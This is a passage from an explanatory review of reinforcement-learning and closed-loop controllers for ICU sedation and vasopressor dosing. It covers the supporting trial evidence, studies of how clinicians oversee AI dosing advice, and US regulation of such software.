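These equations describe an average patient, but people differ a lot. When Moore and colleagues simulated one injection with three values of kₑ, the lowest BIS was 64 at the usual value, 77 when kₑ was 25% lower and 54 when it was 25% higher. Among 18 healthy volunteers, kₑ had ranged more widely, from 0.08 to 0.25. Critically ill patients vary more than healthy people, and *The future of target-controlled infusion and new pharmacokinetic models*, a 2025 review, reports that how a patient distributes and metabolises a drug can change significantly over a short time. It is still unclear which propofol model is most reliable in intensive care, and TrialX lists a study at Hacettepe University that aims to find out.

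The typical curve's prediction can be far from the measured BIS. In the study by Neckebroek and colleagues, patients under computer control had a median estimated effect-site concentration of 1.8 µg/ml, for which the curve predicts a BIS of 73, but their median BIS was 42 or 43. They were also receiving remifentanil, an opioid that strengthens propofol's effect and isn't included in the equation. One of the controllers used this same curve and still kept BIS close to its target, because it kept correcting itself using the measured BIS.

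But feedback can correct only for what the controller measures. The simulated patient that Moore and colleagues built has a BIS but no blood pressure. Training therefore does not penalize a dose that would lower a septic patient's MAP to 45 mmHg, so the controller does not learn to avoid it.

### From simulation to fifteen volunteers

The reinforcement-learning work began with simulated intensive-care patients. Moore, Sinzinger and colleagues (2004), in *Intelligent Control of Closed-Loop Sedation in Simulated ICU Patients*, trained a controller to adjust propofol and compared it with a well-tuned PID controller. The learned controller was more stable and responded faster, both when the BIS target stayed fixed and when it changed. But a controller trained on simulated patients has an advantage when it is tested on similar ones, so this result is weak evidence of which would do better in a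 real patient.

Every five seconds, the controller for the 2014 human study chose one of 15 infusion rates, from zero to 6 ml a minute, based on how far BIS was from its target and how that gap had changed over the previous 15 seconds. The reward was minus the size of the gap, so a BIS of 47 against a target of 40 gave a reward of −7.

Training used Q-learning on one standard simulated man, aged 21 and weighing 75 kg, with kₑ varied at random by up to 25%. Each run began with a random BIS target and random amounts of propofol already in the body. The software completed 50 million runs of 83 minutes each, or nearly 8,000 years of simulated sedation, in about a week of computing. Simulators are attractive mainly because nobody could collect that much experience from patients.

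The discount factor was 0.69 per five-second step, so an error one minute ahead counted only about 1% as much as an immediate one. Propofol takes about 2.7 minutes to reach its peak effect on BIS, so the controller was hardly planning ahead. With the current error and its trend as inputs, it resembled a PID controller without the integral term, except that it had learned its responses. Its success is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning can do the long-range planning that attracts researchers to it for sepsis.

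Moore and colleagues then tested the fixed policy on 1,000 simulated patients with varied bodies, drug sensitivity, measurement noise and surgical disturbances. It met all their performance requirements, and they went on to test it in people.

#### What happened in the volunteers

The 15 volunteers were aged 18 to 26. In a Stanford operating room, the controller brought each volunteer's BIS to either 40 or 60, held it there for about half an hour, then moved to the other target. Halfway through each period, staff applied an electrical stimulus to the thigh to imitate surgery.

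The team scored the controller on three main measures. The median absolute error is the typical gap between BIS and its target, as a percentage of the target. Wobble is how much a person's error varies around its own typical value. The third measure is the share of time BIS was within 5 points of its target. The right-hand column below is calculated from the paper's results for each volunteer, using the same kind of average as the published summary.

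| Measure, both targets combined | Requirement | Published summary | From individual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median absolute error | 7.5% or less | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| Wobble | 5.0% or less | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Time within 5 points | 80% or more | 85.5% | 76.1% |

The published summary meets all three requirements, but the individual results meet only the first. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Control was worse at the deeper target. In the individual results, the typical volunteer was within 5 points of the target 89% of the time at a BIS of 60 and 67% of the time at 40. Moore and colleagues suggest that this is because more propofol has built up in deeply sedated people, so BIS responds less to each change in the infusion.

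The requirements came from earlier studies of closed-loop anaesthesia, and no study had linked them to better outcomes. The trial also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether an anaesthetist or a PID controller would have done better in the same people.

Five of the eight volunteers whose BIS target rose from 40 to 60 appear to have fallen naturally asleep, which the controller could not distinguish from sedation. It correctly stopped the propofol, but BIS stayed low. In one volunteer, BIS was still near 40 after ten minutes without the drug, although the simulator predicted the volunteer would be almost awake. BIS rose only when a clinician spoke to the volunteer and shook their shoulder.

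The mistake was harmless here because the controller stops the drug when the reading is low. A false high reading would make it give more. Activity in the facial muscles can raise BIS, as can pain, and propofol doesn't relieve pain. A patient who grimaces because the breathing tube hurts could therefore receive more sedative when they need an opioid. The stimulus to the thigh produced a clear rise in BIS in five volunteers at the deeper target and eight at the lighter one, and propofol was the only drug the controller could give in response.

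#### Safety provisions and limits

An anaesthetist started and stopped automatic control, and staff monitored vital signs to the usual standard for anaesthesia. Moore and colleagues chose a policy that could not change during treatment, partly because this made the case for ethical approval easier to make. The controller is also easier to check than a large neural network because it is a lookup table with only two underlying measurements.

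The limits on the drug were loose. At 6 ml a minute, a 75 kg person receives 800 µg/kg/min of propofol, ten times the maximum in the Augusta sedation protocol. Rates that high make sense for starting anaesthesia, but not for a ventilated patient in shock. Moore and colleagues warn that the controller couldn't reliably handle a long loss of the BIS signal and would need to be part of a more robust system.

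The published results don't include blood pressure or breathing. The study had about 15 hours of steady control in total, all in healthy young people, so it could have missed any serious harm that takes days to develop. It usefully shows that a learned policy can adjust to differences between healthy people, but both BIS targets were for deeper sedation than most intensive-care patients need.

### Human tests since 2014

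No one appears to have tested a reinforcement-learning controller for sedation or anaesthesia in humans since then, including in 2025 and 2026. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning*, published in 2025, covers three newer reinforcement-learning controllers for propofol, one of which also controls remifentanil. All three ran only in simulation, so their reported improvements in stability or drug use depend on the kind of equations described above.

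Policies learned from patient records have also rarely reached people. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2026. Forty-five used only retrospective evaluation, two used a simulation, and three included a prospective human trial:

- Wang and colleagues (2023) tested blood-glucose control in type 2 diabetes.
- Gao and colleagues (2023) tested a controller for deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease.
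- Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a digital treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery.

None of these trials involved a sedative or a vasopressor. The Parkinson's system is a closed loop, but it adjusts electrical pulses, which don't accumulate in the body as propofol does. At least six of the 50 studies dealt with sedatives or opioids and many more with sepsis, but all of those relied on old records. The 2014 volunteer study came out too early to be among the 50.

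### Propofol controllers that did not use reinforcement learning

#### After heart surgery in Ghent

Neckebroek and colleagues compared two computer controllers with clinicians who adjusted a target-controlled infusion by hand. Their analysis covered 34 intensive-care patients sedated for about six hours after heart surgery. One controller predicted BIS several steps ahead and chose the infusion accordingly. The other kept refitting the dose-response curve to each patient. Both used models of the patient, but neither used reinforcement learning.

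Median BIS was 42 or 43 in all three groups. The computers achieved this with a lower estimated propofol concentration, about 1.8 µg/ml against 2.6, and with smaller typical errors. But the team didn't assign patients at random, and the group under predictive control received more remifentanil as the hours passed, which could account for some of the difference in propofol.

The error comparison may also be unfair. The clinicians were told to keep BIS anywhere from 40 to 60, but the team measured their error from a target of exactly 50. A clinician who held a patient at 43 followed the instructions and was still given a 14% error.

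The Ghent system had more safeguards than the learned controller. If BIS signal quality fell below 50%, it held the propofol at the latest estimated concentration and alerted the nurse. An alarm also sounded if the readings began to oscillate, and the nurse could take over. Automatic control was active for 93% of the time in one computer group and 99% in the other. The concentration limit of 15 µg/ml was much less useful. The typical curve predicts a BIS below 1 at that concentration, so the limit would stop a gross malfunction but not ordinary oversedation.

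#### The University of Chile pilot

The Chilean study, NCT06187545, tested a prototype that adjusted propofol based on brain activity in ventilated patients who needed deep sedation. Neither its registry entry nor its results describe reinforcement learning. *Rendimiento clínico de un sistema de lazo cerrado* (Millar Fritis, Sepúlveda Voullieme and colleagues, 2024), a conference abstract, reports that the team recruited 20 patients and followed the protocol adequately in 14. Each patient had five hours of manual control and five of automatic control.

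By the end of the fifth hour, the average infusion rate was 3.0 mg/kg/h under manual control and 0.7 under automatic control, a fall of 76%. Total propofol fell by 75%. BIS and the doses of fentanyl and norepinephrine did not change significantly.

That is a surprisingly large reduction. Cutting a steady propofol concentration by three quarters, from 3.3 to 0.8 µg/ml, would raise BIS from about 30 to about 97 on the curve that Neckebroek and colleagues used, so something other than the current infusion was probably keeping these patients asleep.

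One explanation is the order of treatment. According to the abstract, manual control came before automatic control, so propofol from the first period could still have been working in the second. The registry entry, University of Chile's *Clinical Performance of the Automated Closed-loop Minimum Viable Prototype*, instead describes a random order with a two-hour gap between periods. Leftover propofol would be a weaker explanation if the order was random. But if manual control always came first, the study can't separate the controller's effect from leftover propofol or from patients needing less sedation as the day went on.

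A second reason for caution is that the manual rate was about 50% higher than the roughly 2.0 mg/kg/h the team had expected from an earlier study. Some of the reduction in drug use may therefore reflect unusually heavy manual dosing. The abstract also gives no results for delirium, time on the ventilator or survival, and a one-day crossover couldn't have measured them properly because each patient received both treatments.

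#### During surgery

The evidence is better in operating theatres. *Closed loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia*, a summary by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, describes a review in which automated systems increased time in the BIS target range by 17.6% and reduced time spent too deeply anaesthetised. Patients also had their breathing tubes removed sooner. Propofol use did not differ, which makes the 75% saving in Chile look even more unusual.

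Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, randomised 180 surgical patients at three Chinese hospitals. Closed-loop control did better, but the main outcome was a score built from control errors and time in range. Surgical anaesthesia also has a clear end, whereas a sedation controller in intensive care might have to work for a week while the patient's condition, other drugs and target change.

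### Norepinephrine controllers that did not use reinforcement learning

#### Septic shock

Merouani, Guignard and colleagues (2008), in *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control*, randomised 39 patients in one French intensive care unit to have their norepinephrine reduced by a controller or by doctors. The controller used fuzzy logic, in which a blood pressure can count as partly "low" and partly "on target", and hand-written rules turn those categories into a dose change. The doctors reduced the dose as they saw fit, and nurses had no weaning protocol.

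The controller took a pressure reading every ten seconds and used the median of 42 readings, so a brief disturbance in the arterial line had little effect. Every seven minutes it could change the infusion rate by up to 20% on its own. When the rate was above 1 mg an hour, two 20% changes in a row set off an alarm, and a clinician had to examine the patient and approve the change. Doctors could take over at any time, and a study manager was always available.

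Patients under automatic control came off norepinephrine after a median of 28.5 hours, compared with 57.5 hours under doctors. Merouani and colleagues call this a shorter duration of shock, but they define the end of shock as the point when norepinephrine stops, and in one group the controller set the dose. The controller may have stopped the drug sooner once patients no longer needed it, without making them recover faster. That would still be worthwhile, particularly as episodes with a MAP below 55 were not significantly more common. A simple protocol in which nurses try lowering the dose every hour might achieve much of the same benefit.

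Seven of the 19 patients under automatic control died within 28 days, as did seven of the 20 under doctors' control. With so few patients, the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from roughly 28 percentage points fewer deaths under automatic control to 32 points more. Time on the ventilator did not differ significantly either.

The trial also had a timing problem. The team had chosen seven-minute intervals to allow for the delay between a dose change and its effect, but estimated during the study that the delay was nearer 15 minutes. The infusion rate rose and fell in waves, as one would expect if the controller acted again before its last change had taken full effect. Merouani and colleagues recommend 15-minute intervals in future studies.

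#### The six randomised trials together

The septic shock trial is one of the six that Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues reviewed. They describe it as the only intensive-care trial, but their table lists three others that treated patients in intensive care.

| Patients | Automatic / manual | MAP goal (mmHg) | Time observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septic shock | 19 / 20 | 65–75 | Until norepinephrine stopped or the patient died |
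| Intensive care after major abdominal surgery | 27 / 26 | 80–90 | 2 hours |
| Intensive care after heart surgery | 20 / 17 | 65–75 | 2 hours |
| Intensive care with severe brain injury | 6 / 12 | Within 5 of an individual goal | 4 hours |
| During abdominal surgery | 15 / 15 | At least 90% of baseline | The operation |
| During abdominal or orthopaedic surgery | 19 / 19 | At least 90% of baseline | The operation |

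In the five trials that did not involve septic shock, automatic control increased time in the target range by 34 percentage points (95% interval 20 to 47), or about 40 extra minutes over two hours. It also reduced time with low blood pressure by 18 points. For instance, *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure*, a 2023 review, reports that the heart-surgery patients spent significantly less time below 65 mmHg.

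The device in the last trial also managed fluids automatically, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of norepinephrine control. Still, the overall evidence is fairly convincing that automatic control holds blood pressure closer to a target than busy staff do, at least for a few hours.

The trials didn't show that patients did better. Length of stay in intensive care and total norepinephrine dose did not differ significantly between groups. The risk of a major complication was 0.73 times as high with automatic control, but the interval ran from 0.15 to 3.44, so the result is compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm. The six trials had 215 patients in total, and a trial would need about 1,900 to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 36% to 30%.

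A larger trial might not show a survival benefit either. In the large septic shock trial described earlier, aiming for 80–85 mmHg instead of 65–70 did not change mortality, so holding pressure more tightly around one target may not change it much. Better control could still prevent kidney or heart injury by avoiding periods of very low pressure. Time in range is also a useful measure only if the range is right for the patient. A controller that holds a patient at 85 mmHg scores perfectly against a goal of 80–90, even if that patient would have been safer at 65.

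Tests in general intensive-care patients have also been short. A registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Computer assisted vasopressor titration in critically ill patients*, describes a plan to run a norepinephrine controller for two hours in 10 to 12 patients, including some with sepsis. Two hours is enough to test whether the pressure signal, software and pump work together, but too short to encounter many of the events that make vasopressor control dangerous, such as a new bleed, an empty syringe at night or a family's decision to stop treatment.

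These trials are useful for developing a learned controller mainly because they test the equipment that would surround it, including the filters, alarms and manual takeover. Trials of a fuzzy-logic device that tracks a target set by a doctor provide no evidence that software trained to improve survival would choose a good target or a safe dose.

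## Does a clinician's oversight make the system safe?

Researchers often treat the clinician as the last safety barrier, expecting a doctor or nurse to catch any bad dose the software recommends. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, similarly argues that learned policies should support a clinician, not control treatment themselves, because of the limits of old records.

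For oversight to work, the clinician has to notice that the advice is wrong, know of a better dose, and have the time and authority to change it. Clinicians are well placed to catch mistakes caused by information missing from the records. They are less likely to notice a dose that looks ordinary but is slightly wrong, because there is no agreed best dose to compare it with.

### Catching extreme doses in a simulated unit

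*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors notice unsafe AI recommendations. The researchers were at Imperial College London and included three of the AI Clinician's creators. In the study, 38 intensive-care doctors each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose hourly doses of fluid and norepinephrine, saw an AI recommendation, and chose again. They then said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

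The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI, and made 152 safe and 76 unsafe. The unsafe ones were extreme underdoses or overdoses, such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure.

| Doctors' response | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop the dose | 29% | 83% |
| Wanted a senior or second opinion after seeing the advice | 36% | 57% |
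| Would stop the dose or wanted another opinion | Not reported | 92% |

The paper's abstract reports that 92% of doctors rejected unsafe advice, but that figure includes doctors who only asked for another opinion. Counting these requests as rejections assumes that a senior colleague would have been available and would have said no, but no senior colleague took part. Doctors had also wanted another opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so much of this caution was not a response to the AI. The 2023 preprint, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues' *Evaluating the Human Safety Net*, reported the rise from 83% to 92% as statistically significant, but it is not significant in the published version (p = 0.08).

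The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 extreme doses, so about 13 would have gone ahead. Doctors in real units would probably stop fewer, because those in the study had no time pressure, were asked to judge every dose, and were given bad advice a third of the time, which would have kept them alert. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of extreme doses may have inflated the result.

Refusing a dose also doesn't free a doctor from its influence. The team measured influence as

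(final dose − initial dose) ÷ (recommended dose − initial dose)

A doctor who starts at 0.10 µg/kg/min, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18 scores 0.2, having moved a fifth of the way towards the recommendation. Scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. But the unsafe doses were further from what doctors had planned, so they changed vasopressor prescriptions more, by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min against 0.01 for safe advice. The 0.08 shift equals four steps in the Augusta nurses' protocol. The doctors who moved most also tended to ask for another opinion, which is some protection if a colleague is available.

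### What colleagues and explanations change

Doctors with less than five years of intensive-care experience asked for another opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for their seniors. The safety argument therefore depends partly on supervision, and a hospital that gives the software to junior doctors at night, with no senior to call, can't rely on the 92% figure.

Colleagues can also weaken a doctor's oversight. In one unsafe case for each doctor, the researcher playing the nurse followed a script and tried three times to persuade the doctor to accept the dose. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, changed their minds and accepted it. The experiment didn't test whether a nurse's warning would stop a doctor from following bad advice, though a real nurse might well give one.

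Explanations are supposed to help doctors see why advice is wrong. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 written cases each, accompanied by no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI dose, or an AI dose with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most. The AI's dose shifted vasopressor prescriptions by an average of 0.05 µg/kg/min, with or without the explanation. How useful doctors said the explanations were did not predict whether they followed the advice.

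That study measured influence, not whether doctors caught errors. The eye-tracking study, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues' *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), comes closer. It covers the 19 doctors in the simulation whose gaze the tracking glasses could record. The screen showed four explanations at once:

- how much better the software rated its dose than the alternatives
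- the predicted change in mortality
- the five most influential measurements
- the three most influential training examples

Doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe. Each explanation drew an average of 94 glances with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but this 25% difference was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that explanations did not appear to protect doctors from bad advice. However, they concede that the study was too small to detect a difference in glances at the explanations, so the result is better read as inconclusive than as evidence of no benefit.

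A more basic reason to doubt explanations of this kind is that they rely on the same estimates as the software's recommendations. If the software overrates a rarely used dose, the explanation will also show a large advantage for that dose. Explanations may work better where the user can check them against something independent. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) argues this for chest X-rays, where a doctor can look at the part of the image the software highlights. By contrast, nothing on a bedside monitor shows whether 0.15 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine is better than 0.20.

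*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking for contrary evidence. It varies a lot between tasks. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. Intensive-care doctors rejected 83% of extreme doses, but they were working within their own specialty on errors chosen to be obvious. Neither result shows how often they would catch subtle errors.

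### When the doctor doesn't know the best dose either

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested harder cases. Their software recommends one of 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment for the next four hours. It finds the 100 most similar moments in other patients' records, groups them by treatment, and picks the treatment with the lowest death rate. In 6,928 held-out patients, its recommendations had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' decisions, using weighted importance sampling. The advantage disappeared in two groups of complex cases: patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and those for whom the plausible treatments differed widely.

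The team then presented six complex cases to 228 American critical-care doctors. Five experts had rated every possible treatment without seeing the software's output, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case. Each doctor received one kind of advice and made one decision without any.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | If doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
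| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. They also did better than doctors without advice, but not significantly (p = 0.077). This is good evidence that doctors can improve on weak advice, but only suggestive evidence that weak advice helps them.

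Doctors improved on poor advice mostly by adjusting it. The team arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other. When the advice was poor, doctors often chose a treatment next to the recommended one, and those choices were much more likely to be optimal than choices further away. One participant described spending more time on the patient because it felt as if someone were "watching over me judging my decision."

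Even so, doctors showed signs of automation bias. They chose the exact treatment the software recommended 27% of the time, compared with 8% among doctors who hadn't seen the advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Warnings could also mislead doctors. When the list of treatments to avoid included good ones, doctors chose the listed treatments 4% of the time instead of 16%.

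The experts' ratings are not patient outcomes, and a doctor reading a written case can't see how the patient responds to the first dose. But these doctors chose an optimal treatment less than half the time on their own, so in cases like these a hospital can't assume that the supervisor knows the right answer.

### Time and authority

The 19 eye-tracked doctors in the Imperial simulation spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each patient. Under the Augusta protocol, a nurse can change norepinephrine every two minutes. A clinician who had to think that long about every change at that rate would have no time for other work.

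The person at the bedside is usually a nurse. Festor and colleagues point out that doctors normally set a target for blood pressure or urine output and leave the nurse to find the dose, so their experiment asked doctors to do an unfamiliar task. For *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024) interviewed a handful of nurses and doctors in London about the AI Clinician. They report that only experienced nurses may adjust vasopressors, under a consultant's control and within the prescription. A nurse who spots a bad recommendation could therefore decline to follow it but still need a doctor to order the right treatment.

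The interviews included a real patient who, four hours into treatment, had a MAP of 71 and a very high lactate of 11.8 on a vasopressor dose of 0.20. The AI Clinician recommended a dose of 0.01. In the published comments, interviewees questioned giving extra fluid and continuing the vasopressor after the pressure had reached its target, but none mentioned the twentyfold cut. A short summary of interviews can't show that nobody noticed the cut, but oversight is supposed to catch recommendations like this.

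One junior doctor would follow the software at night only if it agreed with their own judgement and seemed sensible, and would still rather ask a colleague. Advice used that way can do little to harm patients or improve their treatment.

### The AI Clinician in live units

The AI Clinician team planned to study these questions with live patients. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a first study at two NHS trusts that would hide the software's output from the doctors on duty and compare its doses with theirs. An ethics committee approved the study in January 2022. The registry copy on Syfrah (2022) lists a start date of March 2022, a planned finish of August 2024 and a target of 15 patients. Doctors not treating the patients would state the dose they would choose before and after seeing the software's dose, and rate the software's dose on a scale from "certainly too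 low" to "certainly too high". The study would also record missing data, delays and crashes.

Another copy of the entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, mentions the team's estimate that the software could cut deaths by 10% in relative terms. The study wasn't meant to test that estimate, and its fifteen patients were too few to do so.

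The second study, XP2, would put the software on bedside computers in four intensive care units. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists 64 participants, counting patients and doctors together, and leaves nurses to later studies. According to Syfrah (2023), the study would run from February to June 2023. Doctors would say whether the recommended dose looked appropriate, whether they would change their prescription because of it, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it.

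The XP2 entry also describes XP1 differently from the original plan. According to the entry, off-duty doctors in XP1 looked at batches of patient data, which would test their opinion of the doses but not whether the software can keep up with a patient in real time. The entry also says that XP1 allowed the team to check the software's safety, but gives no figures.

Neither study appears to have any published results as of early December 2026. The XP1 entry was last updated in October 2023 and the XP2 entry in February 2023, and AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* still listed the second study's status as unknown in June 2026. An unknown status means nobody has kept the entry up to date, and doesn't show whether the study failed or even took place. The public evidence so far on how doctors supervise the AI Clinician comes from simulations, written cases and interviews.

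### Supervising a pump that changes its own rate

In the simulation, doctors had several minutes to decide whether to stop a single dose that a machine was about to give. They would not have that time with a closed-loop controller like the one tested on beagles, which recalculates the dose every two seconds, or 43,200 times a day. Nobody can review that many decisions one by one, so the supervisor has to watch for trends.

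A controller that works well can hide a patient's deterioration. If a patient is slowly bleeding and the controller holds MAP at 65 mmHg by raising norepinephrine by 0.005 µg/kg/min every ten minutes, the rate goes from 0.10 to 0.40 µg/kg/min in ten hours. The pressure stays on target throughout, and no single change is large enough to question. A nurse titrating by hand would have made each of those increases and would probably have called a doctor long before the end.

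If the controller then reaches its ceiling or loses the pressure signal, the nurse has to take over a patient who is much sicker than they appear on the monitor. The nurse may also be out of practice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found signs of lost skill among doctors who were used to AI assistance during colonoscopy, although their study was observational. There appears to be no comparable study of nurses who use automatic infusion. The risk is plausible because the controller would make the routine adjustments that nurses now practise on, and return control when something has gone wrong.

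Alarms can alert clinicians to faults, but staff who hear many false alarms start to ignore them, which is called *alarm fatigue*. Suppose there is one fault in 500 hours of infusion, and a warning catches every fault but also sounds falsely in 2% of hours. The nurse then gets ten false alarms for each real one. Karin Molander, an emergency physician who chairs the Sepsis Alliance, told Scientific American that some sepsis warnings are wrong so often that staff turn them off without acknowledging them. The registration of the Imperial simulation, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*, also cites research in which staff frequently ignored AI alerts.

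For a closed-loop controller, an alarm on the drug rate would be more useful than another alarm on pressure. In the example above, an alarm set to sound when the rate had doubled since a clinician last examined the patient would go off after about three hours and twenty minutes, while the pressure was still normal.

### Designs meant to help the supervisor

#### Offering several doses

Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, proposed that software offer every dose it considers nearly as good as the best one. The clinician can then choose among them using knowledge the software lacks, such as a likely side effect. With Q as the estimated value and ζ (zeta) as the loss the designers will accept, a dose joins the set if

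Q(s,a) ≥ (1 − ζ) × the highest Q in that state

If four doses have values of 0.80, 0.78, 0.77 and 0.60, and ζ is 0.05, the cut-off is 0.76 and the clinician sees the first three. When survival is the only reward, giving up 5% at each of ten decisions could add up to a loss of about 40% of the achievable value, so designers have to allow for a clinician who picks the worst of the doses shown every time.

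If the value estimates are wrong, the set can leave out good doses. In the earlier Q-learning example, the software valued three equally good doses at 3.0, 3.1 and 6. With ζ at 0.05, the cut-off is 5.7, so the clinician would see only the overrated dose, and the short list would make the software look certain.

The closest test of this idea with doctors is the part of Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment that gave them options to consider. The share of optimal decisions was almost the same as with no advice. Some participants complained that opposing treatments were shown with similar confidence. Tang and colleagues had more similar options in mind, and three nearby doses of norepinephrine are easier to compare than giving fluid and removing it. But the result is evidence against the assumption that more choice makes doctors think harder.

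#### Abstaining

Software can also withhold advice on patients unlike those in its records. It might do so when too few similar patients received a dose, or when several models trained on the same data give different results. For example, a system that compares a patient with 100 others could be set not to recommend any treatment that fewer than 20 of them received.

Abstention works only when the patient's data look unusual, and the data of a patient with an undetected bleed may look normal. The software would also give no recommendation in many of the complex cases where doctors most want help. In such cases, doctors chose optimally 47% of the time without a recommendation and 56% of the time with a flawed one. If that difference is real, withholding the flawed recommendation would have made their decisions worse.

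An advisory system can abstain with little disruption because the doctor was going to choose a dose anyway. When a closed-loop controller abstains, someone has to take over the infusion, so the controller needs a safe fallback rate and has to give that person enough warning to arrive.

#### Asking before large changes

A controller could make small changes automatically and require a clinician to confirm large ones. The French norepinephrine controller did something similar at higher doses. It could change the rate about 205 times a day, so requiring confirmation every time would have defeated the purpose of automation.

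A rule that requires a clinician to confirm large changes in infusion rate also has to count small changes together, because five increases of 10% raise the rate by 61% without any of them crossing a 20% threshold. A limit on the total change since the last human review prevents this. Confirmation still slows treatment in an emergency, when the patient may need a large change. After dozens of sensible requests, a busy nurse may also approve the next one without reading it.

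### When overriding throws away good advice

The doctors in the simulation would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Most advice from a usable system should be safe, so this would mean many unnecessary interventions. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, which is close to the rate of flagged decisions in the retrained AI Clinician, doctors intervening at the simulation's rates would stop about 17 of the unsafe ones and 284 of the safe ones. More than nine in ten of their interventions would be against safe advice.

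Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the safe advice improves on usual care. If each safe recommendation is slightly better, oversight gives up 284 small benefits to prevent 17 harms, which is worthwhile only if an unsafe dose does at least 17 times as much harm as a safe one does good. That seems likely for extreme doses of norepinephrine, but it may not be for a system whose errors are mild, and close supervision could then cancel most of the system's benefit. If the safe advice is no better than what doctors would have done anyway, overriding it wastes only time, but there is also little reason to install the system.

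The calculation uses rates from a setting where a third of the advice was bad. With one unsafe dose in 50, doctors might trust the software more and override good advice less often, but they would probably miss a larger share of the bad advice.

So neither the software's accuracy nor the doctors' skill is enough to determine how safe they are together. Dane Morey, who studies people working with AI in safety-critical jobs, says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* that the team has to be able to cope when the algorithm performs poorly. But AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), a commentary based on such experiments, reports that bad predictions tend to make experts perform worse. The single recommendation in the sepsis experiment did not worsen doctors' performance on average, even though it was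 usually suboptimal, so the way software presents its advice may matter as much as how often it is right.

A fair test therefore has to measure the clinician alone, the software alone, and the two together on the same cases. For a dosing system, "together" should include the nurse who runs the pump and the senior doctor, who may be asleep. The test also needs enough bad advice to measure how often people catch it. If one recommendation in 50 is unsafe, collecting 76 unsafe ones would take about 3,800 recommendations, and in a live unit some of the unsafe ones would reach patients. Simulation can supply them without hurting anyone, but it needs to include subtle errors and give the doctors other patients to look after.

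## What do regulators require?

A company usually has to get dosing software authorised as a medical device before selling it. Regulators assess a product for a stated use, so connecting an advisory policy to a pump creates a different product that needs its own evidence. The United States has a detailed guidance document for each kind of product, but neither explains how to test a policy learned by reinforcement learning. Europe regulates both kinds as medical devices, and requirements from its AI law will apply to them from August 2028.

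### When advice counts as a device

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets them in guidance that it revised in January 2026:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It works from medical information, such as a single test result or a discharge summary.
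3. It supports a health professional's decision without issuing a specific directive.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for the advice, and so doesn't rely mainly on the software.

Software that recommends norepinephrine doses would fail at least two of these criteria. It would fail one because readings from an arterial catheter are a pattern of repeated measurements. Using less frequent readings may not help, because the FDA also counts hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings taken from a patient's record as a pattern. The agency holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

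The revision changed the third criterion most. According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), the 2022 version treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. The FDA now chooses not to regulate such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. That wouldn't help here, because several norepinephrine doses are usually defensible and the software fails other criteria.

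| Software | Device? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lists fluid options from a hospital patient's daily blood tests | No, if the doctor can review the reasoning | FDA example |
| Warns of deterioration from hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings | Yes | FDA example |
| Detects sepsis and raises an alarm | Yes | FDA example |
| Recommends one norepinephrine dose from arterial pressure | Almost certainly | Fails criteria 1, 3 and 4 |
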